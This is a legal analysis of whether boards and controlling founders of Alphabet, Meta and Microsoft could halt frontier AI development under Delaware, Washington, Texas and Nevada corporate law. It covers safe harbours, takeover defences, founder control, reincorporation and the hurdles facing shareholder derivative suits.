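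In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a shareholder suing over Clearway Energy's deal with its majority owner argued that the amendments were unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge on 27 February 2026. It upheld both the safe harbours and their application to earlier transactions, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* adds that the court rejected the argument that the legislature had stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do equity, the broad authority to prevent unfairness on which fiduciary law rests.

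Whether section 144 covers a halt depends on who benefits. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, the part on directors applies to acts "involving or between" the company and a director, or another business in which the director has a role or a financial interest. A halt that only helps a rival in which a director has such a role or interest may not "involve" the rival, so the board could not be sure of the safe harbour. The part on controlling shareholders is wider. It covers any act that gives the controller "a financial or other benefit" that shareholders generally do not share, which could include a halt.

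Alphabet already has a suitable body for such a decision. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee made up entirely of independent directors. The board would have to give that committee express power to reject the halt and check that none of its members had a stake in the outcome.

The Court of Chancery first applied the amended section in *Ayers v. Foley* (2026), a suit over a $50 million share grant to a company's founder and over the directors' own pay. According to National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026), the court held that the fairness condition means the same as entire fairness. It also treated the grant and the pay as separate transactions because the board had decided them separately. If Meta's board voted for a halt and, in a separate decision, gave Mark Zuckerberg new shares, a shareholder could therefore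 challenge the grant but would find it hard to use the grant to challenge the halt.

### Is a clear conscience a private benefit?

A shareholder might use the words "or other benefit" to argue that a founder who halted AI work for moral reasons gained peace of mind at other shareholders' expense. At Alphabet, insiders hold 58.9 percent of the votes but only 6.9 percent of the shares. If a halt cost the company $200 billion, insiders would bear about $14 billion of the loss and other shareholders about $186 billion.

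The argument that a founder's satisfaction counts as a personal benefit would probably fail, though no court appears to have ruled on it. A founder with these convictions wants a safer world, and the other shareholders would live in it too. Only the satisfaction would be his. If that were enough, judges would have to apply their strictest standard whenever a controlling shareholder cared strongly about a decision. Philip Wrigley, for example, would have had to prove that playing the Cubs' home games only in daytime was fair. Delaware law already treats a founder's knowing sacrifice of the company to his principles as bad faith, which the shareholder who sues has to prove.

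More tangible gains would count as a material interest, which Section 144 defines to include "the avoidance of a detriment". If prosecutors were threatening a founder personally over an AI accident and would drop the case if he halted the work, he would gain something that other shareholders would not. A founder who owned a second AI company would have a clearer conflict. In June 2024, Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk in Delaware, alleging that he had diverted staff and chips to xAI, his separate AI company. If he had also halted Tesla's own AI work, he would have struggled to argue that a clear conscience was his only benefit.

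### Defending the halt against an activist

Suppose the board of a Delaware company without a controlling shareholder ends frontier development, and the stock falls by a fifth. An investment fund buys 6 percent of the company and nominates directors who promise to restart the work. The board adopts a rights plan that stops the fund from going above 10 percent, adds two seats to the board, and fills them with supporters of the halt. The business judgment rule would still cover the halt, but it would not cover the rights plan or the decision to add and fill the seats.

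The Delaware Supreme Court set the test for takeover defences in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa had offered cash for just enough Unocal shares to gain a majority, with risky bonds for the remaining shareholders. Many shareholders might have sold for fear of being left with the bonds. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back the company's shares from everyone except Mesa, for debt worth $72 a share. The court allowed this. But because directors facing a takeover may be protecting their own positions, it held that they must show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate to it.

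Interfering with an election is harder to justify. In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), a fund that owned about 9 percent of Atlas asked its fellow shareholders to enlarge the board and give it a majority. Atlas's directors quickly added two directors so that the fund could not win a majority. The Court of Chancery found that the board had sincerely believed the fund's plans would hurt the company, but still cancelled the appointments. Directors who halt AI work for safety reasons could face the same result if they blocked a shareholder vote, even if they honestly believed the vote would lead to disaster.

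In *Coster v. UIP* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court made the *Blasius* rule part of *Unocal*. Two shareholders each owned half of UIP, a property company, and could not agree on directors. One, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint a custodian. The board, which sided with the other shareholder, broke the tie by selling a third of the company to a long-serving executive. The Supreme Court upheld the sale because appointing a custodian threatened real harm to the business and the executive had been promised a stake for years. It held that directors who interfere with a contested vote must show a real threat and an unselfish motive, and may do only what is necessary to meet the threat. They cannot take the vote away or coerce shareholders, and they cannot justify interfering by claiming to know better than shareholders what is good for shareholders.

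The two extra seats in the example would almost certainly fail this test. The rights plan would have a better chance, since it limits how much stock the fund can buy but leaves it free to campaign. Much depends on the trigger and the reason for it. Voss notes in *The eBay Decision* that the Court of Chancery approved a 20 percent trigger at the bookseller Barnes & Noble and a 4.99 percent trigger at Selectica, where the directors were protecting valuable tax losses that a change of ownership could have destroyed. But in 2021 it cancelled a 5 percent plan at the pipeline company Williams, whose directors feared activists in general rather than a particular one.

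Announcing indifference to profit would hurt directors most here. Under enhanced scrutiny, a judge will not supply a rational reason for the directors. They must prove their actual reason, and Laster stressed that it must be the one they relied on at the time. Suppose they had announced that they were stopping because it was right, whatever it cost shareholders. The fund is offering to earn the money the board gave up. The directors would have to argue that this offer threatens the company, but their announcement would suggest that it threatens only their decision to sacrifice profit. Chandler struck down Newmark and Buckmaster's rights plan at Craigslist on similar reasoning, adding that no evidence showed they had weighed any other business strategy when they adopted it.

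Directors who had stopped for the company's sake could credibly argue that restarting would bring back the dangers to the company that had led them to stop, and that the fund, which might sell within a year or two, would not be around for the consequences. *Paramount v. Time* would help them, because Time's directors had also settled on their plan before the unwelcome bid arrived. A halt adopted after the fund appeared would look much worse. A shareholder could call the halt itself a defence, meant to make the company less attractive, and ask the court to apply *Unocal* to that as well.

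If the directors lost such a case, the court would cancel the rights plan or the extra seats, and shareholders would then vote. The ruling would not force the company to resume training. Section 144 would not protect the directors, because the amendments leave courts free to block devices meant to prevent a change of control or a change in the board.

### Selling the company or its AI business

A court would look more closely if a board sold the whole company for cash to put its models under a more careful owner. *Revlon* requires directors who are selling control to seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders, and courts apply enhanced scrutiny to how they do it. Suppose a bidder with a poor safety record offers $100 a share and one with a good record offers $92. Shareholders who are paid in cash gain nothing from the second buyer's care, so the directors would find it very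 hard to defend the $92 bid on safety grounds alone.

The directors could give weight to safety where it affects what shareholders receive. If regulators were likely to block the careless bidder, shareholders might never receive its $100, and a reasonable board could prefer a more certain $92. If the bidders were paying in their own stock, Alphabet's shareholders, for example, would become part-owners of the buyer and share the losses from its accidents. A merger paid for in the stock of a widely held company usually falls outside *Revlon*, because control stays spread among public shareholders. Laster, quoting an earlier ruling, also wrote that a court should not second-guess directors who chose one of several reasonable alternatives.

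If a company sold only its AI business, it would carry on and its shareholders would keep their stock, so *Revlon* would not ordinarily apply unless the sale were part of a break-up of the whole company. Where *Revlon* does not apply, the business judgment rule would protect a board that accepted less money from a safer buyer because it feared being blamed or sued for what a reckless buyer did with the models. The sale would probably not need a shareholder vote either, because Delaware requires one only for a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. At Sears Hometown, a chain of appliance and hardware shops, lawyers advised that the company could liquidate a division with about two-thirds of its assets without a shareholder vote.

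Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder who sells control to a "looter", a buyer who intends to strip the company of its assets, can be liable to the remaining shareholders if he knew of the danger or was grossly negligent about it. That duty protects the company and its investors, so it would not protect the public from a buyer who ran the company profitably but dangerously.

A board that wanted to accept the lower cash bid could tell shareholders exactly why and let them decide. Under *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), another Delaware Supreme Court ruling, the business judgment rule applies to damages claims over a sale once a majority of disinterested shareholders have approved it in a fully informed, uncoerced vote. Most of them would have to agree to give up $8 a share for safety, which seems unlikely unless the careful buyer raised its bid.

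### Who controls the votes

None of these outcomes is likely at Alphabet or Meta without the founders' consent. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7 percent of its votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed at its June 2026 meeting. Zuckerberg has held around 61 percent of Meta's votes in recent years, with roughly an eighth of its stock. Microsoft has one vote per share, and its largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares.

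| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voting power | Page and Brin, 52.7% together | Zuckerberg, around 61% | Fund managers, each under 10% |
| Could one person replace the board? | No, but the two founders could together | Yes | No |
| Could an activist win a contest for board seats? | Only with at least one founder's support | Only with Zuckerberg's support | Yes, by persuading other shareholders |
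| Who could reverse a halt? | The board, or the founders if they agree | The board, or Zuckerberg | The board, or a majority of shareholders |

Under section 144, a person without a majority of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder only if they have at least a third of the votes and also have managerial power. Page and Brin each hold roughly a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so neither qualifies alone. They would be a control group only if they had an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding". If they disagreed about a halt, the outside shareholders, who hold 47 percent of the votes, would decide the matter.

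### A founder who orders the halt

Suppose Zuckerberg, who is Meta's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder, decides that the company must stop and tells the board so. Laster explained that a controller who directs a company through its board or managers takes on the same duties as a director, so Zuckerberg would have to believe that the halt served Meta. Control alone does not trigger entire fairness, so if he gained nothing that other shareholders did not, the business judgment rule would apply to him as it would to any other director.

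The other directors would still have to decide for themselves. If they voted for the halt merely because Zuckerberg could replace them, a shareholder could argue that they had abdicated, although that claim would matter far more if Zuckerberg also had a conflict. A committee of independent directors with power to refuse him would address both the abdication claim and the conflict. The same applies at Alphabet, where the founders sit on the board but do not run the company. If Page and Brin agreed that Alphabet should halt and pressed the directors to do it, they would probably be a control group.

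If the directors instead refused to halt the work and Zuckerberg used his votes to replace them with people who would, he would be acting as a shareholder. *Sears Hometown* is the main authority on what he may do in that role.

Lampert controlled a majority of Sears Hometown's stock. The company had a large business that lost money every year and a smaller one that had just returned to profit. In 2019 a committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the larger business within about eight weeks and keep the smaller one. The committee valued the plan at up to $9.58 a share, when the stock had spent long periods below $2. Lampert thought the liquidation would raise far less than the committee hoped and bring claims from the dealers who ran the shops. He amended the bylaws to require the board to approve the liquidation twice, thirty business days apart. He also removed the two directors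 he thought were pressing hardest for it.

Minority shareholders sued. Laster held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or the other shareholders on purpose or through gross negligence. A director has a greater duty, to actively promote the company's interests. But Laster also applied enhanced scrutiny, as he would to directors who interfered with shareholders' votes. Lampert had to prove that his objective was legitimate, that he had a reasonable basis for thinking he needed to act, and that he acted in a reasonable way. He proved all three, and lost only over the price at which he later bought out the other shareholders.

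A founder who replaced the board to impose a halt would have to meet the same test. Laster described the legitimate objective as the long-term value of the company, within the law, for the benefit of its owners. Protecting the company from harm counts, so Zuckerberg could say that a dangerous model would ruin Meta. If he said that the halt was justified even if it ruined Meta, he would be admitting to harming the company on purpose. He would not necessarily need a detailed report. Lampert had none, but Laster accepted his testimony because Lampert had spent decades investing in retail and had lived through other chains' bankruptcies. A founder's knowledge of AI might carry similar weight on how a model could fail, but less on what the failure would cost.

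The 2025 amendments have since reduced the risk for a careless founder. Under the new section 144, controlling shareholders owe damages only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, not for breaching the duty of care. A court could presumably still undo the founder's actions.

### A founder who opposes the halt

If Meta's independent directors voted to stop and Zuckerberg wanted to continue, the case would be closer to Sears Hometown, where the board wanted to close a business and the controller, Lampert, thought closing it would destroy value. Zuckerberg could amend the bylaws or replace the directors, as Lampert did, and explain that he was saving the company from an enormous loss. He would very probably win, because his stated purpose would be profit, which Delaware judges readily accept. The minority shareholders might well support him.

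Page and Brin could do the same at Alphabet if they agreed, because its shareholders elect every director annually and can remove them with or without cause. The founders might not need to justify replacing directors if they waited for the next election. Laster applied enhanced scrutiny because Lampert had stepped in to stop a particular plan. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that Laster left open whether the business judgment rule would instead protect a controller who makes changes on a "clear day", when no such dispute is under way. A founder who merely blocks something owes the other shareholders no duty. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders Fiduciary Duties* (2024), he may refuse to sell his shares, vote against a transaction or decline to vote. A board that wanted to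 sell its AI business to a safer owner could therefore do so only if the sale needed no shareholder vote and the founder chose not to replace the directors first.

Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper company Hollinger International, promised in writing to support a sale process that its board was running. He then pursued his own deal and changed the bylaws so that the board could not stop him. The Court of Chancery struck down the changes. A founder who had signed a similar promise to respect the board's safety decisions would be in a weaker position than Lampert was.

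The opposing directors might try to stop the founder by issuing new shares to reduce his voting power. Delaware courts have seldom been sympathetic to this. In *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a majority shareholder's bylaw that stopped the board from diluting it. In 2018 the directors of CBS voted for a share dividend that would have cut the Redstone family's company from about 80 percent of the votes to about 17 percent. The two sides settled before a court ruled on whether the dividend was valid. Directors who tried this to preserve a halt would alter a majority's voting rights, so they would have to satisfy *Coster*. They would need to show that the founder threatened the company itself, and the founder would reply that he was only trying to keep its most valuable business open.

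## Is the answer the same for Microsoft, or for a company that leaves Delaware?

Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware's rulings do not bind a court hearing a suit against its directors. A well-prepared Microsoft board would probably get the same protection for a halt as Alphabet's or Meta's, but Washington's judges have disagreed about how careful directors must be. Texas and Nevada have made directors harder to sue than Delaware has, and a company can move to either state if its board and shareholders approve.

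### The internal affairs doctrine

Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the suit is filed. The usual reason, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a company subject to several states' rules on the same question could face conflicting demands. A California judge who hears the derivative suit over Alphabet's training data should therefore apply Delaware law to the directors' duties.

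Dell Technologies has run its business from Round Rock, Texas, for decades, but its legal home had been in Delaware since 1988. In June 2026 its shareholders approved a move to Texas with 97 percent of the vote (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). KSAT's *Companies moving their legal homes to Texas is good PR* (2026) reported that shareholder suits against Dell would then have to be heard in Texas. The internal affairs doctrine determines only which state's law applies, not which court hears the case, but many companies adopt a bylaw that requires shareholders to sue in the state of incorporation.

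The business judgment rule does not cover claims by outsiders or claims under federal law. A company that moved to Nevada before a halt would still face securities claims if it misled investors about the halt, and antitrust claims if it had agreed with rivals to halt.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, lists Washington as its state of incorporation. Alphabet has been incorporated in Delaware since its creation in 2015. In 2025 Verdict, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Meta was discussing moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas or another state. Meta said it would keep its headquarters in California but did not comment on where it would be incorporated.

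Meta did not propose leaving Delaware at its annual meeting in May 2026. Its proxy statement asked shareholders to elect directors and ratify the choice of auditor (Meta, 2026), and the only other items in Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026) are ten shareholder proposals. Meta is therefore presumably still a Delaware corporation, but this could change quickly because Mark Zuckerberg's votes alone would be enough to approve a move.

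### How careful must Microsoft's directors be?

Section 23B.08.300 of Washington's code requires directors to act in good faith, in a way they reasonably believe to be in the company's best interests, and with "the care an ordinarily prudent person in a like position would exercise". A director who falls short of ordinary prudence is negligent, whereas Delaware courts require gross negligence. If Washington courts enforced the statute literally, a shareholder could win by showing that prudent directors would have asked more questions, or even that they would have continued the training run.

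Richins (2005), in *Risky Business*, argues that the legislature never meant this. He reads the section as a standard of conduct, not a test for holding directors liable, a distinction that Delaware judges also draw. When the legislature passed the section in 1989, its official comments stated that it was not trying to codify the business judgment rule. Under the comments, a court first asks whether the directors met the statutory standard. If they did, the case is over. If they did not, the court asks whether the business judgment rule protects them anyway.

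Washington's judges have not always followed that order. In *Nursing Home Building Corp. v. DeHart* (1975), a company accused the defendants of wasting its money on management fees and leased cars. The Court of Appeals of Washington found no liability because they had acted in good faith and without a corrupt motive, and it endorsed a treatise that would excuse even gross errors of judgment. But in *Seafirst v. Jenkins* (1986), a federal judge applying Washington law ruled that good faith was not enough and left it to a jury to decide whether the directors had used ordinary care.

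The Washington Supreme Court has since made remarks that support both views. In *Spokane Concrete* (1995), it suggested that directors may take risks so long as they comply with section 23B.08.300. It repeated the requirement of ordinary prudence in *Riss v. Angel* (1997), a dispute over a homeowners' association's rejection of a building plan. In *Scott v. Trans-System* (2003), it mentioned only a reasonable basis for thinking the directors had acted in good faith. Richins classes all these remarks as dicta, so none settles the matter.

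Later writers and judges have not settled the question either. *The Business Judgment Rule*, a treatise section on Washington law, quotes *Scott* and *Riss* side by side and treats prudence as part of the test. In 2023 a federal judge called section 23B.08.300 "Washington State's version of the business judgment rule", although the legislature had said it was not, and applied the same presumption a Delaware court would.

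The uncertainty about which legal test applies should not matter for a Microsoft board that paused a training run after reading the test results and asking what the delay would cost, because that board would satisfy either one. It matters more if the board ended frontier development for good. Under an ordinary-prudence test, a shareholder would point to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, whose directors all faced similar dangers and carried on. The Illinois court in *Shlensky* dismissed that kind of comparison, but its ruling does not bind a Washington court, and the conduct of others in a similar position is normal evidence of what is prudent. *Seafirst* also suggests that a jury, which Delaware's Court of Chancery does not have, might need to decide the case, making early dismissal less likely.

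Microsoft's directors could answer that Azure and the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic gave the company more to fall back on than its rivals had. They could also rely on advice from officers, lawyers, accountants and other experts. Washington's statute allows this in much the same way as Delaware's section 141(e), unless the directors know something that makes the reliance unwarranted.

### What could a shareholder win?

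Even a careless Microsoft director would be unlikely to pay damages. Washington law lets companies excuse directors from most damages (*Limitation on liability of directors*, 2023). Under the articles of incorporation Microsoft filed in 2010, directors owe damages for their conduct as directors only in cases of intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, an unlawful distribution to shareholders, or a personal benefit to which they were not entitled.

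Washington's Court of Appeals applied a similar clause in *Joe W. Trimm Et Ano, V. Starbucks Corporation* (2025). Two shareholders had accused Starbucks' leaders of failing to oversee how the company treated unions. One defendant was Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who had sat on the Starbucks board. The court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the suit. Because of the clause in Starbucks' articles, the shareholders had to allege intentional misconduct or knowing illegality by a majority of the directors, and they had not alleged specific conduct by any individual director.

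Nadella would be more exposed to liability if he stopped a training run himself. Microsoft's clause covers only "conduct as a director", and a chief executive who gives such an order is acting as an officer.

The clause concerns only money, so a shareholder could still ask a judge to order Microsoft to resume the work. But the judge would have to supervise a research programme that the directors considered dangerous. William Shlensky failed to get an order for floodlights, which would have been simpler to supervise.

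Investors might do better to replace the directors. Under the same articles, holders of 25 percent of Microsoft's shares can call a special meeting, and no founder has enough votes to stop them.

### How closely does Washington follow Delaware?

Washington follows Delaware closely on procedure. Perkins Coie (2006) reported that a Seattle federal court had required shareholders of the computer maker Cray to meet conditions like Delaware's before suing on the company's behalf. A federal court then asked the Washington Supreme Court which test applies when a shareholder sues without first asking the board, according to Mondaq's *Washington Supreme Court Says No Heightened Barrier to Shareholder Claims*, and the court chose Delaware's in *In re F5 Networks* (2009). The judges in the Starbucks union case later used the updated test that Delaware adopted in 2021, but Tingstad, in *Washington Updates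 its Demand Futility Standard*, cautions that their opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight. They also declined to decide whether Washington recognises Delaware's claims for failure of oversight.

On the merits, the Washington ruling closest to the case of an AI halt concerns diversity programmes at Starbucks. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative advocacy group that owned 56 of the company's roughly 1.15 billion shares, demanded that it withdraw the programmes, which the group regarded as politics at shareholders' expense. The board consulted outside lawyers, managers and subject experts, and refused. The Center sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington dismissed the suit in its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss* (2023). Chief Judge Stanley Bastian wrote that courts of law "have no business involving themselves with reasonable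 and legal decisions" by boards.

That is encouraging for a board accused of indulging its conscience. But Bastian's main ground was that the group was pursuing its own political agenda and could not represent other shareholders, who had overwhelmingly rejected its proposals. A pension fund that lost billions of dollars when Microsoft's stock fell would represent them much better than an activist group with $6,000 of shares. Bastian also found that the complaint did not allege a flaw in the board's process, and a shareholder with good lawyers would allege one.

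### May Microsoft's directors act for the public?

Washington's statute refers to the best interests of "the corporation" and does not mention shareholders. A Microsoft director could argue that this leaves room to consider people outside the company.

The legislature's record suggests the opposite. A 2007 bill, *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors*, would have let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and creditors, the economy of the state and the nation, and "community and societal considerations". The current section contains none of that wording. Bills fail for many reasons, and some legislators may have thought that directors already had this freedom, so the failure proves little by itself. But Washington also lets founders set up a social purpose corporation, a separate kind of company whose directors may give weight to its stated social purposes under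 *Duties of director* (2023). A shareholder could fairly ask why the state would need this if directors of ordinary companies could do the same. Microsoft is an ordinary company whose articles state its purpose as any lawful business.

No Washington court appears to have decided the question. Washington courts often borrow from Delaware law, so a judge would probably start with *Revlon* and *McRitchie*. Microsoft's board, like Alphabet's, should therefore record how a halt benefits the company.

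If the directors instead recorded that they were sacrificing the company to protect the public, their personal risk might be slightly lower in Washington. Delaware does not let a charter excuse bad faith, but Washington's list of what a charter cannot excuse includes intentional misconduct and does not mention bad faith. The directors would argue that stopping a dangerous project is not misconduct, and the shareholder would reply that they had knowingly breached their duty to the company. The shareholder probably has the stronger argument, but the question is unsettled.

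### Texas and Nevada

Both states have put the business judgment rule into statute and narrowed the claims that can defeat it.

| State | When a listed company's director could owe damages | Whether directors may weigh the public's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Disloyalty or bad faith, if the charter excuses carelessness | Only as a means to shareholders' long-term benefit |
| Washington | Intentional misconduct, knowing illegality, improper personal gain or an unlawful distribution, if the articles excuse the rest | Unclear for ordinary companies |
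| Texas | Fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing illegality or an act outside the company's powers | The statute does not forbid it |
| Nevada | Fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing illegality | The statute expressly permits it |

Texas added its version, section 21.419 of the Business Organizations Code, in May 2025. Courts must presume that directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests, whether they took an action or declined to take one. This helps a board that stops work, and it helps a chief executive even more, because Delaware has not settled how far the rule protects officers. A shareholder must rebut the presumption and also prove one of the kinds of wrongdoing in the table.

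The same law lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum share of its stock, up to 3 percent, before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $3 trillion, the 3 percent maximum is $90 billion of stock, so only a few of the largest institutions could bring such a suit over a halt. Most large fund managers own shares in the whole market, so they have less reason than an activist to object if one company loses business to another.

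Nevada's protection is older, and EIN Presswire's *Is “DExit” real?* calls it the broadest among Nevada, Texas and Delaware. In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that a shareholder must show that a director knew the conduct was wrongful. A director who stopped frontier work openly, on legal advice and under a statute that lets her consider "the interests of the community or of society", could hardly have known that it was wrong. Nevada is therefore the safest of the four states for directors who openly halt work for public safety at shareholders' expense. Texas is probably safer than Delaware too, although a Texas judge could still rule that deliberately sacrificing the company is intentional misconduct.

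The presumptions in these Texas and Nevada laws apply equally to boards accused of recklessness or timidity, so a Texas director who shut down a profitable AI business would get the same protection as one who risked the company on it. Neither state designed the laws for cautious boards. State Senator Bryan Hughes, who helped write the Texas changes, told KSAT that he wanted to attract companies, and several of the best-known arrivals came after executives lost in Delaware courts.

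Mondaq's *Insight* counts about 60 listed companies that have changed their state of incorporation since January 2024. Roughly half left Delaware, mostly for Nevada, but five moved from Nevada to Delaware. Only two of the companies that left Delaware were in the S&P 500, so a move by Alphabet or Meta would be unusual.

If Meta moved shortly before a halt, the timing could count against its directors. When the Delaware Supreme Court allowed Tripadvisor to leave for Nevada, it stressed that the shareholders had not pointed to any particular deal the company planned to make after the move. If a board had already decided on a halt and changed states to avoid being sued for it, a shareholder would have a much better argument that the directors had gained something for themselves. The directors would do better to move for other reasons, well before they expected a halt, or to stay in Delaware and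 keep good minutes.

### States that let directors weigh other interests

More than thirty states have constituency statutes, which expressly allow directors to consider people other than shareholders. Legislatures passed most of them in the 1980s and early 1990s to help local companies resist takeovers. Washington's failed bill reflected that purpose, as it would also have let directors consider whether "continued independence" was best for the company. Delaware never passed a constituency statute for ordinary companies.

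Pennsylvania's constituency statute is among the strongest. It lets directors consider employees, customers, suppliers, creditors and communities, and they need not treat any group's interests as dominant. A Pennsylvania board that halted frontier AI work to protect the public could argue that the statute allowed it to put shareholders second. But most constituency statutes still require directors to act in the best interests of the corporation. Courts have also rarely interpreted them, and the groups they name usually cannot sue to enforce them. A board could use such a statute to defend a halt, but the statute would not require one.

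## Who could sue, and how far would the case get?

Anyone who owned Alphabet stock on the day of a halt could sue the directors, but a judge would probably dismiss the case before the directors had to testify. If Alphabet were worth $3 trillion and its stock fell by a tenth after the board voted to end frontier development, a pension fund with 0.1 percent of the shares would lose $300 million on paper and might sue.

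In Delaware, a single share is enough to bring a derivative suit, but the plaintiff must remain a shareholder until the case ends, so an investor who sold all its shares after a halt could not sue on Alphabet's behalf.

### The board's records

The fund's lawyers would first ask for documents, since a derivative complaint needs detailed facts. Section 220 of the Delaware statute lets shareholders inspect company records. Two Nvidia shareholders sued under it in January 2026 for records of the company's agreements to pay the US government a share of its chip sales to China (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*).

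The fund would need a proper purpose, and Goodwin (2025) lists disagreement with a board's decision as an improper one. Its lawyers would therefore say that the fund was investigating wrongdoing, and would have to show a credible basis for suspecting some. This is a low bar, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County* (2020) that a shareholder need not show that the suspected wrong would support a lawsuit. If Larry Page and Sergey Brin had announced that Alphabet was stopping regardless of the cost to investors, the fund would probably get its documents. If they had instead cited liability and lost customers, it might not.

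Since March 2025, stockholders can inspect fewer documents, because the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) limits "books and records" to a list of formal papers. The useful ones here are the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with their decisions, and the questionnaires in which directors declare outside interests. Alphabet could black out anything not specifically related to the fund's purpose.

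Emails and text messages are not on the list. Before the amendments, courts occasionally ordered companies to produce them, as in a 2019 case about the software company Palantir. According to Mondaq, a shareholder who wants them now must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. The Delaware Court of Chancery has awarded one shareholder nearly everything he asked for under the new test, although it took the facts from his own complaint. The court can also order a substitute for missing minutes. A chief executive who stopped the work without a board meeting would leave no minutes, so the fund would have a much better claim to his emails.

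The lawyers would have trouble getting the emails through another lawsuit. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware. They wanted to strengthen their complaint with millions of pages that investors in a separate federal suit had received. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused, according to EIN Presswire's *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*. She said that shareholders ordinarily cannot use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, to show that a board is unfit to handle their claim. The director's email calling a halt terrible for Alphabet would therefore be unavailable to shareholders for quite a while, unless somebody leaked it.

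### Whose claim is it?

The fund wants to sue for its own $300 million. Delaware courts decide whether it can by asking who suffered the alleged harm, the company or the shareholders individually, and who would receive the money or other remedy. This test comes from *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), in which shareholders of an investment bank complained that its board had let a merger close 22 days late.

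If Alphabet gave up a profitable business, the harm would be Alphabet's, and the fund would lose money only because it owns part of the company. The claim would therefore be derivative, and any damages would go to Alphabet. A shareholder could sue directly if the directors had blocked a vote to replace them. It could probably also sue directly for a larger dividend out of the money saved, as the Dodge brothers did.

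This weakens the fund's motive for suing. If the directors and their insurers paid Alphabet $500 million, one of the largest recoveries in any derivative suit, the fund's indirect share would be $500,000 before legal fees. Its lawyers would have a stronger motive, because courts award their fees out of the recovery.

### Could Alphabet's board judge the suit fairly?

Alphabet's directors decide whether the company sues over a claim that belongs to it. The fund must therefore either ask the board to sue or show demand futility, meaning that the board could not fairly consider the request. Asking is a poor choice because the directors who voted for the halt would refuse. In Delaware, a shareholder who asks concedes that the directors were independent enough to answer, so the business judgment rule would protect the refusal.

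The test for futility comes from *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a Delaware Supreme Court decision. Facebook's board had approved a class of non-voting stock that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial, after spending about $20 million on its defence and paying $68.7 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund then sued the directors to recover that money for the company. It lost because it had not first asked the board. The court told judges to ask three things about each director:

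1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

The suit may go ahead if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half of the board sitting when the shareholder sues. Alphabet has ten directors, so the fund would need to disqualify five.

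Seven of the ten directors are independent. In an ordinary dispute over a founder's pay, the fund might hope to disqualify Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and then look for two more. The likeliest would be John Doerr and Ram Shriram, early investors in Google who have sat on its board since the 1990s. The 2025 amendments make disqualifying them much harder. Once a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, Delaware courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction he is not a party to. A shareholder can rebut this only with "substantial and particularized facts".

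Vice Chancellor Will was the first judge to interpret those words, in a suit over William Foley's $50 million share grant from Fidelity National Financial. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Will (2026) held that the presumption applies when a court considers demand futility, and that "substantial" refers to the importance of the facts, not their number. The shareholder pointed out that three directors sat with Foley on the boards of his other companies and had invested with him in the Vegas Golden Knights ice hockey team, and that two of them had also invested with him in European football clubs. Will found these ties insufficient because the shareholder alleged nothing to suggest that Foley could deprive the directors of money that mattered to them. The shareholder needed to disqualify six of eleven directors and had already conceded five, so failing to disqualify these three ended the challenge to the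 grant.

By that standard, serving on the board with Page and Brin for twenty-odd years would not disqualify Doerr or Shriram. Bouchard, Darby and Lu conclude in *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* that the amendments have made challenges by shareholders of listed companies materially harder.

A more basic difficulty for the fund is that usually no one profits from a halt. Doerr's closeness to the founders matters only if the founders gained something from the halt or are likely to be liable for it. Unless a director owned part of a rival, the fund would have to rely on the second question and argue that at least five directors face a substantial likelihood of liability for the halt.

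### Exculpation

Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware statute allows charter clauses that spare directors from damages for carelessness. Under *United Food*, a claim that such a clause excuses does not create a likelihood of liability. The fund could therefore prove that Alphabet's board voted after a ten-minute phone call, with no figures, and still fail. It would have to allege something the clause cannot excuse, in practice bad faith or a personal benefit.

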